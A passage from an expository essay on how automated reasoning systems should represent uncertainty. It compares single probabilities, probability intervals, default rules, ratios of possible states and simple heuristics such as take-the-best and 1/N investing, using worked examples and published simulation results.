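A Bayesian can reply that the two credences respond differently to new evidence. If every bias was equally likely at the start, one more head raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.505 for the well-tested coin and from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested one. A program with a full prior therefore represents the difference, but a user who sees only "0.5" can't tell which case applies. Designers can look for this problem by rerunning the program with other priors that fit the evidence equally well. If the recommended action changes, the evidence hasn't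 settled the decision.

### Probability intervals

Suppose one expert gives a probability of 0.6 that a river will flood this spring and another gives 0.8. Under an interval policy, the system reports "0.6 to 0.8". Lehner argues for this policy from the premise that an expert system should contain the common knowledge of its experts. A single number can't represent what they have in common when they disagree. But if each expert is coherent and every interval in the system includes all the experts' credences, any interval derived from those intervals will too. For example, the system can derive that the probability of no flood is between 0.2 and 0.4, and both experts will agree.

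Averaging experts' credences can also hide what they agree on. Suppose one engineer thinks that each of two pumps has a 1/3 chance of failing, another thinks 2/3, and both regard the failures as independent. Averaging gives a 1/2 chance that each pump fails and a 5/18 chance (about 0.28) that both do, whereas independence would give 0.25. Under the averaged credences, one pump's failure is therefore evidence that the other will fail, although both engineers deny this. This may still be sensible if one of the engineers is right, since a failure suggests that the more pessimistic one is.

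The right credence can lie outside the interval. If flood and no flood were equally likely beforehand and the two experts have independent evidence, their reports multiply the odds of a flood by 1.5 and by 4, giving odds of 6 to 1, or a credence of 0.86. Intervals are therefore better for representing expert opinion faithfully than for extracting as much information from it as possible.

They also suit domains where the designers know how likely single events are but not how the events are related. In the delivery example, an interval system would give a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 that the bridge and the ferry are both available, without choosing a single value.

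### Deciding with an interval

To act on an interval, a user needs a further rule. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules using a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The user can choose one of six options:

| Option | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
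| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

A pessimist picks the option with the highest minimum, which is option 5, and an optimist picks the one with the highest maximum, which is option 2. Other rules only eliminate options. Interval dominance removes an option if its maximum is below another option's minimum, so it removes only option 4. Maximality removes any option that some other option beats at every probability in the interval. This eliminates option 6 as well, because option 1 always does slightly better. E-admissibility keeps only the options that are best at one or more of the probabilities, which leaves options 1, 2 and 3.

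The pessimist's choice is not the best one at any probability in the interval. He could improve on it by choosing at random, with a 20% chance of option 2 and an 80% chance of option 3, which has an expected gain of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The pessimistic rule also protects only against ignorance of the probabilities. As *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out, it accepts a known risk of disaster whenever the gamble is favourable on average.

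E-admissibility leaves the user with three options and no way to choose between them. A person may be glad to learn that the evidence doesn't decide the matter, but an automatic system has to act. Its choices may each be reasonable but poor together, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, you know nothing about a coin's bias, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The expected gain from each could be anything from −10 to 15, so a pessimist who considers them separately refuses both. Together the bets always pay 5, so he gives up a certain gain. Anyone with a single credence in heads would accept at least one bet, because A is favourable below 0.6 and B is favourable above 0.4.

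A pessimist who knows both offers are coming can treat them as one decision and accept both. An inference system that answers queries one at a time, without knowing what its users will do next, can't plan this way.

### When evidence widens the interval

New evidence can make an interval wider, an effect called dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether some statement is true, such as "the Lena is longer than the Mekong". A friend who knows the answer paints over a fair coin, then writes the statement on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with the statement face up.

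Before the toss, your credence in heads was 0.5. Now you know the coin landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads has to equal your credence in the statement. If your credence in the statement is the whole interval from 0 to 1, your credence in heads becomes that interval too. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

This can make free evidence harmful. Suppose a bet wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Before looking at the coin, a pessimist expects to gain 2.5 and should accept. After looking, he sees a possible expected loss of 10 and refuses, so he would do better to decide without looking. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply to him because it assumes a reasoner with single credences.

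Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, attribute dilation to missing information. In their example, two patients, Oreta and Tang, join a trial in which one of them, chosen at random, will receive treatment I and the other treatment II. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. You then learn that Tang has treatment I. The probability now depends on which treatment is better, which the model doesn't specify, so it widens from 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1.

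On this account, dilation can be useful to a designer because it identifies a relation she should investigate. Gong and Meng also show that the same evidence can widen an interval under one updating rule and narrow it under another, so a designer who chooses intervals must also choose an updating rule. Giving up intervals may not avoid dilation's underlying problem, because Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that a much broader class of theories allows rational people to become less opinionated as they gather evidence.

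An interval may also fail to move at all. Suppose a test is positive for 99% of people with a disease and for 1% of people without it. If a doctor's interval for the disease runs from 0 to 1, it stays the same after a positive result, because Bayes' rule never changes a credence of exactly 0 or 1. If her interval starts at 0.01 to 0.99, a positive result changes it to 0.5 to 0.9999. The designer therefore has to exclude 0 and 1, and the lower end of the updated interval depends heavily on the lower bound chosen at the start.

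Intervals are also difficult to score. The Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to report a single credence honestly. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) shows that no score does this for intervals unless the forecaster knows something about how the user will act on them. If his credence in rain is 0.6 to 0.8, one report may have the best expected score at 0.6 and another at 0.8. In the paper's solution, the user tells him how likely she is to use each of several decision rules, such as averaging or assuming the worst, and a randomly chosen rule determines his score.

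### Sets of probabilities in machine learning

Despite these difficulties, some researchers want machine-learning systems to use sets of probabilities much more widely. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single probability distribution can't fully express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1/52, but it may be different for an unknown deck, which could have missing cards, duplicates or jokers. Calibration doesn't solve this problem. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that calibration gives the user no information about how far a particular prediction may be from the true probability.

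Manchingal and colleagues tested two image classifiers on a photograph of a pug from a collection of images that mislead standard networks. A standard network classified it as a swing with 95% confidence. A network that assigns belief to sets of answers classified it as an Arctic fox with 33% confidence, which is also wrong but much less likely to mislead a user. On a common image benchmark, four methods based on sets were generally more accurate, better calibrated and better at detecting unfamiliar images than the methods they were compared with. Some of these four methods also train their networks differently, so sets may not explain all of the improvement. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that using sets can take a lot of computation, that researchers have no accepted overall measure for comparing methods, and that nobody knows whether the approach will work for the largest models.

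*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) takes the opposite approach and derives every measure of uncertainty from a single distribution and the decision at hand. Uncertainty is the loss you expect from your best action, and the reducible part is how much you expect more data to lower that loss. This separates ignorance from chance in the two coins without using sets. If the loss is squared error, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25 for either coin. More tosses won't reduce this for a coin known to be fair, but if the coin is untested and all its possible biases are equally likely, learning the true bias would reduce the expected loss to 0.17.

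This answers the claim that a single distribution can't represent ignorance, but the figure of 0.17 depends on assuming that all biases are equally likely. Sets are most useful where nobody can defend such an assumption and the user cares about the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests agents that judge each option by its lowest expected value over a set of models. Their advantage in the worst case is good evidence for using them when the worst case is what matters, but weaker evidence when the user wants the best average result.

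### Default rules

Lehner thinks that default rules, which jump to conclusions and may later withdraw them, are a reasonable policy in a domain that meets three conditions:

- People design the cues to support correct conclusions, especially where a mistake could do harm.
- Anyone who acts on a false conclusion that could lead to harm will find out that it was false.
- There is time to reverse the action before serious harm occurs.

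An airport meets all three conditions for a traveller who arrives early. Her boarding pass lists gate 12, and she assumes her flight will leave from there unless she hears otherwise. The airline wants her to find her flight, so it announces changes. If she misses the announcement, the screen at gate 12 will show another destination. She then has 40 minutes to walk to the right gate. Estimating the probability of a gate change would take effort and gain her almost nothing.

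Part of her reasoning is that she would know if the gate had changed. Lehner shows that this is surprisingly hard to translate into probabilities. Suppose she "believes" a statement when her credence in it exceeds 0.9, and has a rule that if she doesn't believe the gate has changed, she should be 90% sure that it hasn't. She then becomes more cautious and raises both figures to 99%. If her credence in a change is 0.95, she doesn't count as believing it, so by her rule she should be 99% sure that the gate is the same. By trying to be more cautious, she has reached a stronger conclusion on less evidence.

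The main objection to default rules is the lottery paradox, in which a reasoner assumes that each ticket will lose and so concludes that no ticket will win. Suppose 2% of the airport's 500 daily flights change gates. The traveller's default, that a flight will keep its gate, is right 98% of the time. But a manager who applied it to every flight and combined the results would likewise conclude that no flight will change gates today, when he should expect about ten changes.

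Poole found in *What the Lottery Paradox Tells Us About Default Reasoning* that ordinary knowledge can cause the same trouble. A program told that Tweety is a bird may assume that he is typical in every respect. It would then infer that he flies and so isn't an emu, that he is of normal size and so isn't a hummingbird, and that he doesn't nest on the ground and so isn't a sandpiper. If every kind of bird is unusual in some way, the program rules them all out. Some systems then can't even conclude that Tweety flies.

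Poole proved that no default system can have all of these properties:

1. If it knows only that something is a bird, it applies each of its defaults about birds.
2. If it draws two conclusions, it also accepts them together.
3. It can store either-or facts and any defaults that don't directly conflict.
4. It never concludes something that it knows to be false.

For the proof, suppose the program has the fact that every bird belongs to one of n kinds and, for each kind, a default that a bird is not of that kind. Property 3 allows this. If its only information about Tweety is that he is a bird, it infers by property 1 that he isn't of the first kind, isn't of the second, and so on. It then infers by property 2 that he belongs to none of them, which violates property 4.

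A designer has to decide which property to give up. Many systems based on probability give up the second, so they can accept that each flight will probably keep its gate without accepting that all the flights will. Another option is to treat defaults as conventions of communication, so that anyone who tells the program about Tweety has to mention whatever is unusual about him. If defaults clash, somebody has broken the convention, and the stored information should be corrected.

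In Lehner's domains, people have good reason to keep to the convention, but a fraudster has reason to break it. A program might pay any invoice that matches a known supplier unless something looks wrong. This works well with honest suppliers, who label their invoices clearly, complain if the money doesn't arrive, and return overpayments. But if a criminal copies a supplier's letterhead and announces a new bank account, all three conditions fail together, because he has designed the cue to mislead, the real supplier may not complain for a month, and by then the money is gone.

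The program's accuracy may barely change. If 5 of 1,000 invoices are forged, it is still right 99.5% of the time, but the forgeries cost $250,000 at $50,000 each. The designers should therefore track how much errors cost and who benefits from them, as well as how often they occur. They should also stop assuming that an invoice is genuine because nobody has objected to it, since the person who knows that the bank details are false has every reason to keep quiet.

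### Ratios of possible states

Lehner's last policy is to count possible states, as in the delivery example. The list of possible states may itself reflect experience, which is a better reason to use the policy than its guarantee of reliability.

Laplace's rule of succession says that if an event has occurred on all N occasions so far, the probability that it will occur next time is

(N + 1) / (N + 2)

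Lehner shows how a learner can reproduce this rule without counting occurrences. Suppose the learner considers four statements: the bus is late (a), the bridge is jammed (b), there is a match at the stadium (c), and the home team has a cup tie (d). These can be true or false in 16 combinations, and a is true in 8 of them, so the learner's credence in a is 1/2. Each time the bus is late, the learner adds a rule to its causal explanation and removes the combinations that the rule forbids.

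| Late buses so far | Rule added | Possible states | States with a late bus | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 16 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 1 | if b, then a | 12 | 8 | 2/3 |
| 2 | if c, then b | 8 | 6 | 3/4 |
| 3 | if d, then c | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |

The pattern continues for longer chains. N rules link N + 1 statements, and if any statement in the chain is true, so are all the statements before it. There are therefore N + 2 possible states: none is true, only a is true, only a and b are true, and so on up to all of them. Statement a is true in all but the first. The credences are the same as those of a Bayesian who began by treating every frequency of late buses as equally likely.

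This suits a system that learns cause-and-effect rules and keeps no statistics. The more often something happens, the more causes the system will have found for it, and the larger the share of remaining states that include it.

However, the same observations can give different figures, depending on the shape of the explanation. Suppose the learner connects every new cause directly to the late bus (if b, then a; if c, then a; if d, then a). After three late buses, a is true in 8 of the 9 remaining states, so the credence is 0.89 instead of 0.8. After ten, it is 1,024/1,025, compared with 11/12 under Laplace's rule.

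The policy also fails when rules come from somewhere other than experience. Let a be "Rover is a brown dog" and b be "Rover is a dog". With no rules, each is true in two of the four possible states, so each has a credence of 1/2. Adding the rule "if a, then b", which is true by definition, leaves three states. The credence that Rover is a dog rises to 2/3 and the credence that he is a brown dog falls to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Rover. A designer can test for this fault by adding definitions to the system and checking whether its credences change.

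### Choosing among the policies

When the probabilities are known, Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, also recommends credences for users who want the best average result and lists for users who want to limit how bad the result can be. When the probabilities are unknown and the designers have limited data and no model they trust, Simeone recommends sets of probabilities.

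One system can combine several policies. The invoice program could keep its default for small bills from familiar accounts and estimate a probability of fraud whenever the bank details change. The table includes two policies from earlier sections, conformal lists and Lehner's rule for two experts.

| Features of the domain | Suitable policy | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Users need one figure; errors add up case by case; good records or known chances | Single probabilities | Equally plausible priors lead to different decisions |
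| Experts disagree, or nobody knows how events are related; a person makes the final choice | Probability intervals | Intervals too wide to guide a choice; evidence widens them; separate refusals add up to a certain loss |
| Helpful cues, reliable feedback and time to backtrack | Default rules | Somebody profits from errors; complaints arrive late; users combine many conclusions |
| The system adds a causal rule after each occurrence and keeps no statistics | Ratios of possible states | Credences change when someone adds a definition or rearranges the causes |
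| Users want to limit how badly things can go; past cases resemble new ones | Lists of possible answers | Very long lists; most misses fall on unfamiliar cases |
| Two calibrated experts with unknown overlap; reliability matters more than accuracy | Pass on the more informative expert | Records become available that would reveal the overlap |

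## Testing policies when the inputs are imprecise or the data few

The features of a domain narrow the choice of policies, but they don't show how well a policy will work when its inputs are rough guesses or its designers have only a few past cases. To find out, designers can simulate problems whose true probabilities they know, add errors to the inputs, and compare each policy's output with the truth. If they have records of past cases, they can also fit each policy to some of them and test it on the rest.

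### Lehner's simulation

In *Robust Inference Policies*, Lehner (1990) took the first approach. He was responding to people who avoid formal methods because the input probabilities are often guesses.

Each of Lehner's simulated problems has one hypothesis, H, and four pieces of evidence, all true or false. A full description takes 31 probabilities, because the probability of each piece of evidence may depend on H and on all the earlier pieces. Lehner drew the 31 numbers at random between 0 and 1 and treated them as the true probabilities. He then replaced each with an "assessed" probability, chosen at random from an interval around the true one. The width of this interval is the error range. With a range of 0.4, a true probability of 0.7 becomes a number between 0.5 and 0.9. Lehner cut the intervals off at 0 and 1, so at a range of 2 the assessed probabilities do not depend on the true ones.

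He compared five procedures. All but the first use likelihood ratios, which divide the probability of a piece of evidence if H is true by its probability if H is false.

- Full Bayes applies Bayes' rule to all 31 assessed probabilities.
- Naive Bayes treats the pieces of evidence as independent once H is known, so it multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio for each piece.
- Strong naive Bayes does the same but ignores ratios between 2/3 and 3/2.
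- The simple linear rule adds 1 for each item in favour of H and subtracts 1 for each item against it, counting the prior as an item. It turns the total, s, into a credence of (s + 5)/10.
- The strong linear rule counts only ratios above 3/2 or below 2/3, and only priors above 0.7 or below 0.3.

For example, suppose an engineer gives a pump a 0.5 chance of failing this month, and four sensor readings have likelihood ratios of 4, 3, 1.2 and 1/2. Naive Bayes gives odds of 7.2 to 1, or a credence of 0.88, and strong naive Bayes gives 0.86. Under the simple linear rule, three readings count for failure and one counts against, which gives 0.7. The strong linear rule drops the reading with a ratio of 1.2 and gives 0.6.

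Lehner used three measures, averaged over 1,000 random problems. The first was squared error. The second was sensitivity, the difference, in standard deviations, between the average credence in H when H is true and when it is false. The third was relative error, the proportion of a user's commitments that are wrong. Lehner assumed that a user accepts H at a credence of about 0.65 or more, rejects it at about 0.35 or less, and otherwise makes no commitment.

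| Error range | Squared error: full Bayes | Squared error: strong linear | Sensitivity: full Bayes | Sensitivity: strong linear | Relative error: full Bayes | Relative error: strong linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.166 | 2.32 | 1.56 | 0.086 | 0.092 |
| 0.4 | 0.108 | 0.172 | 2.08 | 1.48 | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| 0.8 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 1.51 | 1.06 | 0.185 | 0.168 |
| 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.219 | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.258 | 0.224 |
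| 1.2 | 0.264 | 0.239 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.337 | 0.328 |
| 1.6 | 0.345 | 0.265 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.448 | 0.444 |
| 2.0 | 0.387 | 0.276 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.494 | 0.496 |

With exact inputs, full Bayes has the lowest squared error of any possible procedure. Its error grows quickly as the inputs become less precise, and at a range of 1.2 it does worse than both the strong linear rule and answering 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25. Full Bayes stays ahead on sensitivity until the inputs are almost worthless. The strong linear rule leads on relative error for ranges from 0.4 to 1.6.

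These results are consistent because full Bayes gives extreme credences even when its inputs are bad. The strong linear rule needs a net lead of two strong items to reach 0.7, the threshold for committing, so it committed in only about 40% of cases, compared with about 85% for full Bayes. At an error range of 1.0, the linear rule commits correctly in about 310 of 1,000 cases and wrongly in 90, while full Bayes commits correctly in about 630 and wrongly in 220. The extra commitments are worth having unless a mistake does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

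A designer who wants fewer mistakes could also keep full Bayes and raise its thresholds. If its credences follow bell curves with the separation in the table, raising the thresholds until it commits in only 40% of cases would reduce its relative error at a range of 1.0 from 26% to roughly 16%. That is lower than the strong linear rule's 22%, so the rule's advantage on this measure comes mostly from committing less often.

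The advantage also shrinks in what Lehner considered a more realistic version of the simulation. In the first version, he calculated the simple procedures' inputs from the 31 assessed probabilities, which let many of the errors cancel. In the second, he applied errors directly to the few numbers each simple procedure needs. At a range of 0.4, the strong linear rule's relative error was then 0.113, barely better than full Bayes at 0.115. At a range of 1.0, the rule was worse, at 0.268 against 0.250. A third version, which hid one of the four pieces of evidence, increased the rule's advantage.

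### Building the errors into the model

Lehner's full Bayes procedure treats every assessed probability as exact. A Bayesian would object that it should allow for error. Lehner calls this objection "both correct and irrelevant". He argues that if the designer describes the errors correctly, the procedure is back in the condition without error, and if she describes them incorrectly, the same problem recurs in her description of the errors.

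The first half of this reply is only partly right. Correctly allowing for error makes the credences reliable, but it can't restore the information the errors destroyed. At a range of 2, a Bayesian who knew how Lehner had generated his numbers would answer 0.5 every time and score 0.25, compared with 0.088 without errors. She would still beat both procedures in the table. At every range, her expected squared error would be no higher than that of any rule using the same inputs, including the strong linear rule.

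An imperfect description of the errors can be better than none, although the second half assumes otherwise. At an error range of 1.2, an assessed probability of 0.95 could come from any true probability above 0.35. The average of these, weighted by how likely each is to produce that assessment, is about 0.70, so the designer should read 0.95 as 0.70. If she wrongly thinks the range is 0.8, she will read it as 0.80, which adds about 0.01 to her expected squared error on that number. Taking 0.95 at face value adds 0.06. But if the assessments are exact and she assumes a range of 1.2, she adds 0.06 by reading a true 0.95 as 0.70.

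So the designer needs some idea of how large the errors are. She could ask her experts for probabilities that she can check against records, or recalibrate the system's output on past cases. But a simulation like Lehner's needs the same information. If she trusts that information enough to choose the strong linear rule, she can also use it to correct a Bayesian procedure. The linear rule is still much easier to build, since it requires 9 probabilities instead of 31, and for most of these it only matters whether a ratio passes a cut-off.

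### Bias, variance and noise

Designers who estimate their inputs from data face a similar problem when they have few cases. Suppose the owner of a chain of cafés wants to predict how many customers a new branch will get on Sundays. The true average is 110, with a standard deviation of 20 from Sunday to Sunday. She can use the average of the branch's Sundays so far, or always predict 100, the average for her other cafés.

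The expected squared error of any such prediction has three parts. Let f be the true average, let y = f + e be the number of customers on the day, and let g be the prediction. Since g depends on which Sundays are in her records, let m be the average of g over all the records she might have had.

1. The error, y − g, equals (f − m) + (m − g) + e.
2. Squaring this gives the squares of the three terms plus three products of pairs.
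3. The products average to zero. The first term is a constant, the other two have averages of zero, and the chance variation on a new Sunday is independent of the old records.

This leaves

expected squared error = (f − m)² + average of (g − m)² + average of e²

The first part is the squared bias, the second is the variance, and the third is noise, which no policy can remove. With four Sundays of data, the branch's own average has no bias, a variance of 20²/4 = 100 and noise of 400, for a total of 500. Always predicting 100 also totals 500, because it has a squared bias of 100, no variance and the same noise. The fixed prediction is better with only one Sunday of data (500 against 800), and the branch's average is better with 16 (425 against 500).

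Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, show the same effect with curves. They fitted polynomials to London's temperatures on samples of 30 days from 2000. Higher-degree polynomials always fitted the sample better, but a fourth-degree curve made the best predictions for other days. In a second example, where the true pattern was a third-degree curve, a second-degree curve predicted better than a tenth-degree one, even though it could never match the pattern exactly, because the tenth-degree curve changed too much from sample to sample.

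### Take-the-best and equal weighting

Gigerenzer and Brighton use this account to defend heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. People use two well-known heuristics to judge which of two things has more of some quantity, based on cues, which are features associated with having more or less of it.

Equal weighting, or tallying, counts the cues in favour of each option and picks the option with the most. The psychologist Robyn Dawes promoted it in the 1970s. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that Dawes became interested in earlier research by Ted Sarbin and Paul Meehl on how well simple statistics predict diagnoses and academic performance. When Dawes presented his own results at conferences, distinguished colleagues told him the results were impossible.

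Take-the-best uses one cue at a time. It has three steps:

1. Look up the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers it gives among the pairs where it favours one option.
2. Stop at the first cue that favours one option.
3. Choose that option and ignore the remaining cues.

Suppose you want to know which of two German cities has more people. The cues, in order of validity, are whether a city has a team in the top football league, whether it is a state capital, and whether it has a university. City X has only the football team, and city Y has only the other two cues. Take-the-best stops at the football team and chooses X, while tallying counts the cues and chooses Y, two to one.

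A linear rule with weights of 4, 2 and 1 gives X 4 points and Y 3, so it agrees with take-the-best. It will do so for every possible pair, because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1, so the first cue that separates the cities outweighs all the later ones combined. Weights with this property are called noncompensatory. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the linear rule would choose Y by 5 points to 4.

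Naive Bayes can produce these weights. It assumes that the cues are independent once the answer is known, and weights each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right. Validities of 80%, 67% and 59% correspond to odds of about 4, 2 and 1.4, whose logarithms are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. Take-the-best then makes the same choices as naive Bayes without adding up the weights. With validities of 80%, 75% and 70%, the last two cues together outweigh the first, and take-the-best chooses the less probable answer for cities like X and Y.

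Sometimes the exact weights don't matter. If X had a football team and were a state capital, while Y had only a university, X would be ahead after the first cue and after every later one. Any positive weights that don't increase down the list would favour X, and so would both heuristics. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2021) reports Özgür Şimşek's finding that this pattern and noncompensatory weights are both fairly common in real problems. It also reports that Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia found that take-the-best does well when cues differ greatly in validity, equal weighting does well when their validities are similar, and both do well when there are few cases for each cue.

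Research on ecological rationality consists largely of finding such conditions. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the mind as a toolbox of specialised rules, each suited to some environments. They argue that no heuristic is good or bad in itself, and they reject the common view that people use heuristics only to save effort and lose some accuracy by doing so. Their toolbox is close to Lehner's proposal, although Lehner was designing machines.

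### Tests on 20 data sets

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested these rules on 20 real data sets. The tasks included predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate and which of two houses sold for more. The researchers fitted each rule to half of the objects in a data set, tested it on pairs from the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. The main comparison used cues that they had reduced to "high" or "low" by splitting the values at the median. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, give the average accuracy on the test pairs:

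| Policy | High-or-low cues | Original cue values |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 73% | not listed |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Tallying | 69% | not listed |
| Linear regression | 68% | 76% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 65% | not listed |

Linear regression estimates the weights that best fit the training data. It fitted the training half of the data better than either heuristic, take-the-best or tallying, but predicted the other half slightly worse. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while regression and tallying used 7.7.

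The results show that two very simple rules can compete with regression. They are often cited as evidence that less information can lead to better predictions, but naive Bayes, which uses all the high-or-low cues and their estimated validities, beat both heuristics. Regression also lost more accuracy than take-the-best did when the researchers discarded the exact values, and the two tied when regression could use them.

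Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects accuracy by training each rule on between two and ten objects from 19 of the data sets. Tallying was the most accurate with two objects, and take-the-best with the original cue values was the most accurate with three or more. Trained on seven objects, take-the-best was right 74% of the time, close to the 76% it reached when trained on half the data. Regression needed nine objects to overtake tallying.

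Take-the-best seldom had the cues in the right order after so few objects, but this made little difference. Its performance depended on whether it had learned each cue's direction, such as whether having a university goes with a larger or smaller city. It got the direction right about 60% of the time after only two objects and about 80% after ten. The researchers also asked people to guess the directions for ten of the data sets. In most of these, take-the-best did about as well with their guesses as it would have after learning from half the objects. A designer with almost no data might therefore ask experts for each cue's direction rather than for precise weights.

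Naive Bayes did poorly with tiny samples because an observed validity of 100% or 0% can cancel out all the other evidence. A cue that has been right in the only pair seen so far, for example, has an observed validity of 100%. With two training objects, naive Bayes was right only 50% of the time. Replacing each observed validity with Laplace's estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, raised its accuracy to 58%.

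A test must also use new cases. Nick Chater and colleagues reported in 2003 that a neural network and other complex methods beat take-the-best at predicting city populations once training covered more than 40% of the cities. But their test included the training cities, which favours methods that memorise. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, when Brighton redid the analysis and tested only new cities, take-the-best beat the other methods at every sample size.

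Gigerenzer and Brighton also found that matching a heuristic to its domain doesn't always make it the best predictor. Take-the-best has no bias in an artificial environment they built with noncompensatory weights, but a more elaborate version, which re-estimates the validity of the remaining cues at each step, predicted better there because its variance was lower. The ordinary version predicted better in a second environment, where the cues were highly correlated. So even a designer who knows that the true weights are 4, 2 and 1 should test how well each policy learns them from as many cases as she will have.

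### Dividing money equally

Investors face an especially difficult estimation problem. Under the standard theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, an investor chooses a portfolio by balancing its expected return against its variance. This requires estimating every asset's expected return and how each pair of assets moves together. Under the equal-weighting rule, called 1/N, the investor simply puts the same amount into each of N assets.

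DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 models based on this theory and its extensions, using seven sets of monthly returns. They measured the Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), the certain return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. None of the models was consistently better than 1/N. They calculated, from figures typical of the US stock market, that the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors usually use five or ten years of data.

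An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), explains why small errors are so harmful. Two assets each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio has half the money in each. But suppose an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. When two assets have equal variance, the theory makes the amount in each proportional to its expected return minus the correlation times the other's expected return. This gives 0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0108 for the first and 0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09 = −0.0091 for the second. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the portfolio has 635% of the investor's money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing and selling the second to buy more of the first.

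DeMiguel and colleagues used 1/N, an equal split across assets, as a benchmark and did not recommend it as an investment strategy. Their simulations showed that the optimising models should outperform it when the data record is long, when the best portfolio is much better than 1/N, and when there are few assets.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat 1/N on every data set and measure, but more of them beat it in particular cases. With ten years of data for each estimate, the standard model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one set of 24 US portfolios, compared with 0.19 for 1/N. On a set of industry portfolios, its ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for 1/N. Even on the 24 US portfolios, the standard model had a lower certainty equivalent than 1/N, 0.0034 a month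 against 0.0080.

### Heuristics as Bayesian limits

With four Sundays of data, the café owner could also predict halfway between the branch's average and 100. This halves the bias to 5 and cuts the variance from 100 to 25. Her expected squared error is then 25 + 25 + 400 = 450, lower than the 500 she would get by predicting either the average or 100.

A Bayesian can arrive at the same compromise. Suppose the averages of new branches vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 10. After n Sundays, Bayes' rule (with bell-shaped distributions) puts a weight of n/(n + 4) on the branch's own average and the rest on 100. After four Sundays, each gets half the weight. If the owner believed that branches hardly varied, almost all the weight would go to 100, whatever the data. Always predicting 100 is therefore the limit of Bayesian reasoning as the prior gets stronger, and using only the branch's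 own average is the limit as it gets weaker.

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved similar results for tallying and take-the-best. Their model for tallying starts from ridge regression, which chooses weights to minimise

Σ (prediction error)² + θ × Σ (weight)²

When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, as a bell-shaped prior centred on zero does. Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the direction of each cue is known, so no weight can have the wrong sign. As the prior gets stronger, the data matter less, and all the weights shrink towards the same tiny size. Only the sign of the weighted total affects the choice between two options, so multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the choice. In the limit, the model counts cues, which is tallying. For take-the-best,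 they used a different prior, which makes the model ignore correlations between cues.

They then varied the strength of the tallying prior on Czerlinski's 20 data sets, using 10, 20 or 115 training pairs where a data set had that many. An intermediate prior predicted best every time. Ordinary regression also beat tallying here because it could no longer get a cue's direction wrong. This agrees with what Katsikopoulos and colleagues found about tiny samples.

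Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy when computation is not a constraint. On their account, heuristics beat regression because regression gives the data too much weight, and a model with a suitable prior would beat both. Lehner's full Bayes procedure had a similar flaw because it treated noisy inputs as accurate. The strong linear rule's conservative scale worked like a crude prior.

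Still, a designer has to choose the strength of her prior before she sees the new cases. She can't learn which strength to use next time from a curve showing that some intermediate strength was best. She can estimate it by holding back some of her data, but with ten cases she may choose badly. The portfolio study also gives reason for caution, because several of its 14 models were Bayesian or mixed different strategies, and these didn't consistently beat 1/N either. Tallying may therefore be a sensible choice, especially when an expert is confident about the cue directions.

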